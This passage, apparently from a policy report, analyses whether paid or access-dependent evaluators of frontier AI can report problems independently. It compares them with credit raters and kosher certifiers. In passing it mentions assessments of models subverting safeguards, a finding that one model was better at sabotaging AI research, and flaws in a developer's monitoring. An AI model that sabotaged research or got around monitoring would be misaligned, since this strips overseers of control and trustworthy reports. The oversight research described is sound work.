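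Future access matters more to evaluators when their agreements are brief. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a longer assessment that has broader access, but they have not settled the details. METR's second planned assessment also depends on agreement about its scope. Both evaluators may have to write critical reports while they negotiate what they can examine next.

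A developer can also penalise an evaluator without dismissing it, by giving it less time, narrowing the next assessment or refusing a request for records. Outsiders would notice if OpenAI dropped one of the four evaluators it had named publicly, but they would probably not notice a refused request. Transluce therefore plans to publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

### The agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

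OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a different task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its announcement at length:

- Apollo Research will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
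- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

At Anthropic, the embedded evaluators come from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. They will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of any of the five agreements.

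| Evaluator and client | Money and resources | Access | Publication | Other ties to the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no payment from AI companies | Samples of saved models, training and test records, and monitoring records from one large training run | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Cheap use of AI companies' products; earlier investigations at OpenAI |
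| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems; approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Earlier joint research and repeated assessments of OpenAI's models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; selected tests and safety documents | Editorial control, subject to redactions; no public results on internal-only models | Further assessment planned for early 2027 |
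| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire uses its own analysis platform | Researchers inside OpenAI examine models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Employee-like access | No industry standard for reporting, according to Anthropic | Parent company Accenture promotes business use of Anthropic's tools |

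ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones both describe the work of Apollo Research and Goodfire, but neither mentions whether OpenAI pays them a fee.

Goodfire least fits the definition of a third-party auditor, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement is much like contract work. He also relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale can influence a company as future fees can, because its owners have reason to please the buyer. Goodfire's reported refusal suggests its owners valued other opportunities more, though it doesn't rule out a later sale.

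Accenture's position resembles that of the accounting firms that sold consulting to their audit clients. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's tools, so a damaging report about those tools could reduce its sales even if Anthropic did not retaliate. Accenture has many clients outside AI, and a dishonest report could lose it some of them. Whether that risk restrains the people at Faculty depends on how Accenture rewards them and who reviews their conclusions, as it did with Andersen's partners in Houston. NPR asked both companies about the possible conflict. Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not address it.

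Anthropic defended paying Accenture directly by saying the work was important and urgent. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said it preferred pooled or government funding in the long term. Anthropic was also discussing embedded work with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

Faculty, the paid evaluator, has employee-like access, while the unpaid evaluators at OpenAI do not. If those terms hold in practice, Faculty may be better placed to find problems and Transluce freer to report them. An audit needs both, so the absence of a fee does not by itself make one agreement better than the other.

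### METR's donors

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. The new commitments may cover several years. Spread over five years, they would come to about $14 million a year, roughly the 2024 level.

Donors who support an evaluator can take the place of the other clients in the deterrence condition. Those who give to METR because they trust its reports may stop if they learn that it hid something. Under the illustrative values used earlier, an auditor reports a problem if its other income at risk is at least eight times what it would lose with the client. With $71 million in funding, METR would then report a problem as long as losing one developer's access cost it no more than about $8.9 million. With $13.6 million, the limit would be $1.7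 million. Both limits are too high, because an evaluator that lost donations would also save the cost of the work it no longer did.

A large budget protects an evaluator only to the extent that donors would keep supporting it after a developer excluded it. Donors might stop supporting METR if they give because it has access to the leading developers. If METR would lose 20 percent of its funding when one developer shut it out, that developer would control a share well above the 11 percent at which concealment becomes worthwhile under the same illustrative values.

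METR could use $71 million to hire more researchers, but it would still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends both on whether a company pays the auditor and on whether the auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

### How much time evaluators get

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. In a disclosure that NPR describes, SecureBio noted that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four business days, spread over six calendar days.

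Such a short period mainly lowers the chance of finding a problem. But SecureBio's acceptance of the terms also shows how little bargaining power it had, since it would have had no early access to Astra if it had refused. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

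The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had even less time at first. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI had the three of them, two from METR, in for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. They needed another invitation from OpenAI each time they wanted to check more of the evidence themselves.

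Longer agreements ease this problem but leave the developer in control of scope. In October METR published a proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour at a developer. Mother Jones quotes METR's request for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". In November OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the proposal. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, but the first phase covers a single training run. Within that run, METR can still set its own priorities and choose which experiments to run.

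### Approved interviewees

Altman had spoken of "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's, and several researchers accused OpenAI of abandoning the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was among three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in October. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

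Much of the criticism concerns limits on conversations with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo's evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

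An employee may know that colleagues ignored a test result when the documents show only that OpenAI ran the test. Under Apollo's terms, an employee outside the approved group can't pass this on without OpenAI learning of the contact. OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and Mikita Balesni, another of the three, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals give remaining staff a reason to be cautious, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

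OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and could obtain official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

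OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, which justifies checking evaluators' backgrounds and keeping laptops on the premises. That interest is a weaker reason for identifying every employee who wants to raise a concern, because OpenAI can already redact secrets from the final report. Although Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise, he calls the evaluators good choices and their investigations valuable. But he points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

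### Redactions and what readers can learn from them

Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee says that a monitoring system failed for a week. If Apollo finds evidence of this in the system's records, it can report the failure, subject to redactions of confidential details. If Apollo can't access those records and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

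The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and an official statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm something cannot tell whether it is a serious problem or a rumour.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see the report first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report.

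These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. In the pilot, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement. In the deterrence condition, this right raises the chance that outsiders will notice omissions from a report.

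It does less for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce may examine at least one such model but cannot publish results about it. If that model deceived its users and the released models did not, Transluce's public report could be entirely accurate and still give readers too favourable a picture of OpenAI. The board committee would know, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

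### What the White House accord asks

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that the accord sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks.
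2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal and external auditors and ensures that the company acts on them.

The National Law Review notes that the accord does not define "independent auditor", set qualifications or testing methods, or require anyone to publish the results. It also imposes no penalties. A company could satisfy the third item with an auditor that it chose, paid and could replace after one unwelcome report.

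On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories to agree on dates. SpaceX attended for xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carries the Reuters account of the White House statement, gives two deadlines.

| Date | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
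| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic already had its agreement with Accenture. A company with no evaluator on 3 December had four weeks to appoint one. It could sign a contract in that time, but the new evaluator could not learn much about its systems. The deadline may give established evaluators some leverage, because a company that rejects their terms must quickly find someone else. That leverage is limited, because a company can choose a less demanding auditor under the accord and faces no legal consequence for missing the deadline.

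### Has an evaluator softened a finding?

Evaluators' dependence on AI developers is well documented in METR's and SecureBio's own disclosures and in the published terms at OpenAI. No public evidence so far shows that an evaluator changed or withheld a conclusion to keep a developer's favour.

The closest case concerns gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download. In what OpenAI calls a methodology review, METR examined how the company had judged the risk that someone would retrain the models for harm. METR had recommended that OpenAI state clear criteria for its danger thresholds. METR's draft review discussed OpenAI's response, partly by comparing the published research paper with an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers unpublished drafts confidential. METR (2025) did so, disclosed the removal in a footnote and said that the change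 had not altered its conclusions.

OpenAI's control over confidential material therefore deprived readers of some evidence about how it had responded to criticism. This does not show that METR was less willing to report a problem. METR mentioned the edit, which an evaluator trying to please OpenAI would have had little reason to do.

Other reports suggest that evaluators can disappoint a developer and keep working with it. METR and Redwood Research publicly reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI announced METR's new assignment 25 days later. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a February 2026 assessment that found OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. Apollo still got its four-month pilot. On the same day in February, Apollo listed its decision not to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which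 denied Anthropic an outside endorsement.

These examples are encouraging, but they are not very demanding tests. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had already fixed the flaws in its production safeguards. This made the report less damaging, although the two groups had not verified the fixes. A finding that a model is unusually capable may even help a developer's reputation. OpenAI would have more reason to resist a report that it had broken a safety promise, and the November agreements do not include an investigation of whether it has.

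Developers also control one of the main channels through which evaluators' results reach the public, the system card, which is the report a developer publishes with a new model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said it includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers cannot tell whether a result was left out because it was irrelevant, confidential or unwelcome. Evaluators that publish their own reports reduce this problem, but outsiders still cannot compare those reports with the drafts the developer saw first.

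## When only a few companies buy audits

Six companies signed the White House accord. An evaluator that loses one of them as a client can turn to at most five other signatories, while a large accounting firm that loses a client still has hundreds or thousands of others. When a few clients buy most of the audits, quasi-rents can offer less protection, because an auditor with few clients has little other income to lose if it conceals a problem.

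### Few clients, few auditors or few users

Concentration can occur among clients, among auditors or among the users who rely on audit reports, and the effects differ. Under the deterrence condition, an auditor does better to report a problem when

d × q ≤ p × (q + a × R + L)

where q is the client's quasi-rent, d the added chance of dismissal for reporting, p the chance of exposure, R the quasi-rents from other clients, a the share of R lost on exposure, and L any other penalties.

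A shortage of clients limits R. The next table uses the earlier illustrative values (d = 0.5, p = 0.1 and a = 0.5) and assumes that all clients are worth the same.

| Auditor's clients | Chance of exposure at which reporting pays, without other penalties | Other penalties needed if that chance is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 4 times the client's value |
| 2 | 33 percent | 3.5 times |
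| 3 | 25 percent | 3 times |
| 6 | 14 percent | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 8 percent | None |

A lenient auditor is also harder to spot when it has few clients. Suppose one company in ten has a serious problem. If an auditor with 100 clients reported no serious problems, it would look suspicious, since the chance that all 100 are sound is about 1 in 38,000. With six clients, the chance is 53 percent, so outsiders learn very little from a run of clean reports.

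If there are few auditors, an unhappy client has few others to switch to, which lowers d. But a and L also fall, as they do for the four largest accounting firms. If d halves to 0.25, an auditor would need only four equal clients to make reporting worthwhile, instead of nine. If a also falls from 0.5 to 0.1, it would need 16.

Powerful users can make a small market work better. If every developer needed insurance and only three insurers offered it, those insurers could refuse reports from an exposed auditor, and its other clients would have to leave. That pushes a towards 1, at which point five clients are enough. Large users can also afford to investigate a report they doubt, which raises p. However, a large user that asks only for a certificate, and doesn't care how strict the auditor was, rewards the auditor that grants one most easily.

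### Reputation among a few issuers

Credit rating agencies have faced all three kinds of concentration. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to many securities backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers). When critics accused them of being lax on purpose, the agencies replied that they would never risk their reputations that way.

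*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examined that defence in a formal model. In the model, reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough, because a good reputation makes its false ratings worth buying. The paper also found that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. This fits the model, but agencies that honestly underestimated the risk of falling house prices could have produced the same trend.

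The income from elsewhere serves as R in the deterrence condition. With the illustrative values, an evaluator with a single AI client would need other business worth eight times as much as that client. If its customers outside AI would withdraw only a tenth of their business after a scandal about an AI audit, the other business would have to be worth 40 times as much as the client. A large consulting firm might have that much. An evaluator that works only on AI has to rely on other developers and, if it is a nonprofit, on its donors.

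In Mathis and colleagues' model, reputation can fail to keep a rating agency honest. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, adds that an agency may want two reputations, a public one for credibility among investors and a private one for leniency among issuers. Issuers know more than investors about what they are selling, so they can recognise a generous rating that investors take at face value. In a market with few issuers, the same ones keep coming back, and a generous rating on one deal can win the agency the next. Frenkel argues that this explains why agencies inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities and collateralised debt obligations (repackaged bundles of debt).

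A private reputation for leniency can turn the auditor-size argument upside down. Suppose that a concealment which stays hidden from the public raises the value of the auditor's other clients by a fraction b, because they hear about it privately and expect similar treatment. The deterrence condition becomes

d × q ≤ p × (q + a × R + L) − (1 − p) × b × R

With the illustrative values, having other clients still strengthens deterrence if b is below about 5.6 percent. Above that level, every additional client makes concealment more attractive. If b is 10 percent, an auditor with nine equal clients expects to gain from hiding a problem even if reporting it carried no risk of dismissal.

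This can happen only if other clients learn something that outsiders don't. Thousands of unrelated companies could hardly share such a secret, but half a dozen that hire one another's staff might. A single client that returns with each new product would already know it from its own earlier audits.

Not all economists blame the issuer-pays arrangement. *Rating Agencies*, by Cole and Cooley, presents a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay, and information is distorted only because the buyer of a rating need not reveal it. Cole and Cooley focus instead on regulators' reliance on ratings. Banks and insurers may need less capital if they hold highly rated securities, and many pension funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, which have a relatively low risk of default. Investors subject to such rules benefit from a high rating whether or not it is accurate.

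The incentive to protect a reputation may also change over time. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, models a credit rating agency whose reputation varies in value with its fees, the chance of defaults, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. In a boom, fees are high and few borrowers default, so an inflated rating earns more and is less likely to be exposed soon. AI evaluators face a similar problem if developers are growing fast, serious failures are rare and developers can hire away the evaluators' best staff.

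### Large issuers and a new competitor

*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compares mortgage-backed securities from large and small issuers. For securities sold during the 2004 to 2006 boom, investors demanded higher yields from large issuers than from small ones with similar ratings, and the prices of the large issuers' securities later fell further. This would fit with agencies rating their biggest customers more generously and investors partly seeing through it. The evidence is indirect, because large issuers' loans may have been riskier in ways that the agencies honestly missed. But if investors already discount an agency's ratings of its largest customers, they will be less surprised when inflated ratings are exposed, and the agency has less to lose from exposure.

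Adding another agency to a market with too few may not improve its ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when Fitch began to challenge Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which had long dominated the rating of corporate bonds. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share grew more, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to bond yields.

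Their ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, Becker and Milbourn compared companies that S&P rated below investment grade with those it rated investment grade. The lower-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that those industries were not harder to judge. Fitch's choice of bonds did not explain the higher ratings either, since the bonds it rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies. They also predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares alone, to exclude the influence of later events. Other researchers dispute that competition caused the decline. *Does Increased Competition Affect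 Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the effect with its own controls for outside influences, and weighed it against the view that agencies do not sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition may have reduced the future income that kept the older agencies careful. Under the deterrence condition, that alone would not weaken deterrence, because an equal fall in the value of every client reduces the temptation along with the punishment. Competition does weaken deterrence if it makes a client's threat to leave more credible, which raises d. Issuers seldom carried out this threat, since Moody's and S&P still rated more than 99.95 percent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. But an agency may give in without testing whether the issuer would leave.

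The investment bank Lehman Brothers, a powerful user of credit ratings, helped Fitch become a full competitor to Moody's and S&P. Until July 2005, Lehman classified bonds in its index by the lower of their Moody's and S&P ratings. It then switched to the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. Under the old rule, a bond counted as junk if Moody's rated it just above the investment-grade line and S&P just below. After the change, Fitch's rating determined whether such a bond counted as investment grade, so the issuer had a strong reason to seek a favorable rating from Fitch.

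Which competitor gains market share also seems to matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, another rating agency, did. The study also found that stronger regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

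*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) reports that Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition may penalise good-quality ratings. The essay also quotes a passage describing rating quality as having "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. A downgrade lowers the price of bonds investors already own. An AI developer's shareholders, or a business that has built its products around the developer's model, may be just as reluctant to see an unfavourable audit.

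### Why kosher certification works better

Kosher certifiers check that food complies with Jewish dietary law, and the food companies pay them. In 1925, New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40 percent of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credits private agencies with making kosher certification highly reliable since then. The essay favours private certification over government inspection and gives no error rate for today's certifiers, so its claim of reliability is weaker than its account of how the market works.

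More than 10,000 companies make kosher products in the United States, and five of the more than 300 certifiers control over 80 percent of the market. If market share reflects the number of clients, those five average about 1,600 clients each. With the illustrative values for dismissal and client losses, an auditor with 1,600 equal clients would report a problem even if the chance of exposure were only 1 in 1,600. The deterrence condition therefore suggests that a market with a few auditors serving many clients, like the kosher market, is much safer than one with many auditors serving a few clients.

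The chance of exposure is probably far higher than that. Religious Jews make up only about 8 percent of the people who buy kosher food because it is kosher, but they watch the certifiers closely. They call agency hotlines when, for example, a product labelled dairy-free lists milk as an ingredient, and they warn one another.

Kosher certifiers also check each other. An agency that certifies ice cream relies on whoever certified the vanilla extract in it. The ice cream isn't kosher if the extract isn't, so the agency has good reason to examine the other certifier's standards. Most agencies certify both ingredients and finished products, so they depend on each other's work. A scandal at one agency also damages trust in all of them.

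Having the client pay does not guarantee such results. Cato's essay mentions a food safety auditor that rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Shoppers can read a list of ingredients, but they could not have known about the dead rodents that inspectors later found at the company's plants.

| Condition in kosher certification | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
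|---|---|
| Thousands of clients | No |
| Customers prefer certified products | Not clearly; developers sell widely without a full audit |
| Certifiers compete on reliability | Partly; evaluators value their names but need access from the same few developers |
| Certifiers depend on one another's work | Hardly yet |
| A few large certifiers can agree on standards | Partly; evaluators have begun to use voluntary standards |
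| Vigilant customers | Partly; outsiders can test released models but not internal ones |
| A shared sense of mission | Yes, at many nonprofit evaluators |

The condition that AI could most easily meet is that certifiers depend on one another's work. Hospitals, banks and software companies build products on a small number of models. An auditor that certified a hospital's diagnostic tool would have to rely on someone's assessment of the model inside it, and would share the blame if that assessment proved false. Hundreds of such auditors could press for reliable reports on six developers, even if none of them audited a frontier developer.

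### Counting the developers

The accord's six signatories are a reasonable first count of the clients for frontier audits. Brundage and colleagues' broader definition of a frontier developer might add others, including some in China, but an American evaluator cannot count on getting access to Chinese developers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) also assumes six developers, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each.

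Even an evaluator that served all six would have too little to lose. If its quasi-rents matched those market shares, and the other illustrative values applied, it would report on one of the two largest clients only if the chance of exposure was at least 20 percent, and on one of the four smaller clients only if the chance was at least 11 percent. For an evaluator that serves only one or two developers, which is closer to the present situation, the minimum would be 33 to 50 percent if its clients are of equal value.

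These figures are based on the assumption that the other developers react to a scandal as an accounting firm's clients might. With so few clients, the result depends heavily on what they want. If all six prefer leniency, exposure loses an evaluator no business with the other five, so a is zero. Penalties from outside the market would then have to be worth four times the client to make up for the missing loss of business. A strict evaluator would get no work inside any developer, and readers would see only lenient evaluators' reports.

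If all six want rigour, the same small market can be very strict. A developer that dismissed an evaluator would expect the next one to report the same problem, which lowers d, and the other developers would drop any evaluator that hid something, which raises a. If d is 0.2 and a is 1, an evaluator with two equal clients already does better to report. Lenient and strict auditors can both find customers in a market of thousands, but when there are only six customers, two or three changing their minds can decide which kind of auditor survives.

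Developers have some reasons to want strict audits. A developer that has spent heavily on safety needs a credible auditor to prove it, and all developers would suffer if an accident at one led to tighter rules for everyone. But each gains most if its rivals face strict audits while its own is lenient. A joint commitment could solve this problem if it specified how strict the audits must be, but the accord doesn't.

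An evaluator can show that it isn't afraid of developers by testing their models uninvited. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) modelled rating agencies that can publish ratings nobody has asked for. An unfavourable unsolicited rating improves the agency's reputation by showing investors that it resists inflating ratings. It also lets the agency charge issuers more, because they fear a bad rating if they refuse to buy one. An AI evaluator can likewise test a released model without permission and publish the results. It could continue this work after a developer ended its access, so it would have less to lose by displeasing the developer. But it would be troubling if an evaluator that also sells services to developers used their fear of bad results to charge them more. Uninvited tests also cannot reach unreleased models or internal records.

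### Who else could demand strict audits?

Brundage and colleagues say that users, investors, insurers and policymakers all need reliable ways to check developers' claims. But needing reliable reports doesn't mean these groups will insist on them. Brundage and colleagues list creating stronger incentives for companies to accept audits among the field's most urgent unsolved problems, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

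Demand from customers or insurers would change both sides of the deterrence condition. If they refused to rely on an exposed auditor, its other clients would have to leave, which raises a. If they also saw it as a warning sign when a developer dismissed its auditor, developers would do so less readily, which lowers d. Suppose a rises from 0.5 to 1 and d falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Before the change, an evaluator with three equal clients would do much better to conceal a problem than to report it. After the change, it would do better to report the problem, although an evaluator with only one client would still conceal it.

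Insurers have the clearest interest in accuracy because they pay if a report is wrong. They also see claims, which can reveal what an auditor missed. But an insurer cares only about losses that its policies cover. It would want a careful report on whether a model leaks customers' data, but would have less interest in a catastrophe that would exceed the policy limit or bankrupt the insurer. A developer with enough money can also go without insurance.

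Investors about to buy shares in a developer want to know about hidden problems, but those about to sell may prefer that others find out later. Even a long-term shareholder bears only the part of the harm that reduces the company's value. Investors are therefore more likely to demand strict checks on risks that could destroy the business, such as the theft of a model, than on harm to people who cannot sue.

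Developers have too many business customers to easily satisfy them all with private favours, but most of these customers are too small to demand anything on their own. Judging by kosher food, a small, attentive group may have enough influence if losing it would be costly. Banks and hospitals could form such a group because they answer to their own regulators. But they would mainly ask about the reliability and security of the products they use, so a developer could satisfy them with an excellent audit of its public models and still keep outsiders from examining its internal ones.

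A government can do more than any of these. It can refuse to buy from a developer without an acceptable audit, make audits compulsory, or ask to see what a public report leaves out. But a rule that merely requires an audit certificate would give developers a reason to find a lenient auditor, much as rules that rely on credit ratings gave investors a reason to want high grades. A government that is a major customer of AI developers, or wants them to beat foreign rivals, might tolerate lenient audits.

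### Nine industries compared

Governments can also examine companies directly. Stein and colleagues compared nine inspection and audit systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union for large online platforms. They scored each industry on its criticality, which combines the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking companies' claims and the sensitivity of the information. They also considered how concentrated each industry was. They ranked the industries by how far public bodies wrote the rules, collected the evidence, judged it and supervised private auditors.

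Public bodies had a larger role in audits where criticality and concentration were high. In aviation, they take a large part in every stage of an audit. For devices that use radio frequencies, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. The next table shows seven of the nine cases. The concentration index is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal companies would score 1,000, and the six AI developers in Stein and colleagues' example score 1,875.

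| Industry | Concentration index | Stein and colleagues' label | Public staff for audit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 1,500 | High | 40 |
| Aviation | 1,030 | High | 1,800 |
| Securities ratings | 615 | Medium | 30 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 557 | Low | Under 30 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 211 | Medium | Under 30 |
| Medical devices | 191 | Low | 1,200 |
| Company accounts | 138 | Low | Under 30 |

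Stein and colleagues assume that an audit system works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry, but they did not measure whether the audits worked. They also do not claim that concentration or criticality caused governments to step in. Their comparison therefore shows where governments do more of the auditing, but it is not evidence that they should.

The evidence on concentration is especially thin. The labels do not always match the index, since power grids are labelled more concentrated than radio devices despite a lower score. Medical devices have one of the lowest scores and one of the largest public staffs, which suggests that criticality matters more than concentration, as Stein and colleagues think. The score for company accounts covers the whole accounting industry, including tax preparation and payroll services, so it does not show that four firms dominate the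 auditing of large companies. The staff figure for accounts counts two posts at the SEC but leaves out the inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

Concentration may still matter because it could make public audits more feasible. Public bodies expand slowly, so they struggle to inspect thousands of companies or products, but six developers release few enough frontier models for a public team to examine each one. Stein and colleagues estimate that a demanding adversarial test, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. If six developers each released four major models a year and each test took 50 people one month, a permanent staff of 100 could test every model once. Stein and colleagues expect that a full programme of public audits in a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff.

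## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A client can influence its auditor by choosing it, paying it and dismissing it. Each power affects the auditor differently, and a reform can remove one while leaving the others in place. Because most clients hold all three, people often treat them as one problem and propose to solve it by having someone else pay.

### Selection, payment and dismissal

The client's power to dismiss its auditor enters the deterrence condition through d, the added chance of losing the client for reporting a problem. If the client can neither dismiss the auditor nor refuse to renew the engagement, d falls to nearly zero, and so does the expected cost of reporting. Even a small chance of exposure then makes reporting worthwhile for an auditor with a single client, provided that some other body can remove an auditor that lies. The quasi-rent q now favours only honesty, because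 the auditor can lose it by being caught lying but not by reporting a problem.

Changing who pays the auditor may leave the condition unchanged. The auditor in the earlier pricing example would lose $440,000 of future income if its client left. If an industry fund paid the same fee but the client could still replace the auditor, the auditor would lose the same amount if dismissed. The table compares four arrangements for an auditor with two equal clients, using the earlier illustrative values and counting each client as worth 1.

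| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client selects, pays and can dismiss | 0.50 | 0.15 | No |
| A fund pays, but the client selects and can dismiss | 0.50 | 0.15 | No |
| Client must keep the auditor for five years, then may replace it | 0.34 | 0.15 | No |
| An outside body assigns the auditor, and the client cannot dismiss it | 0 | 0.15 | Yes |

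The five-year contract helps only a little. In the case shown, the auditor finds a problem in the first year, so the contract postpones the loss of income by four years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that reduces the loss by about a third.

A client that pays its auditor can reward a favourable report directly, with a bonus or extra consulting work, even if it can't dismiss the auditor. If someone else paid the auditor, the client could still offer a bribe, but it couldn't disguise the bribe as an ordinary fee.

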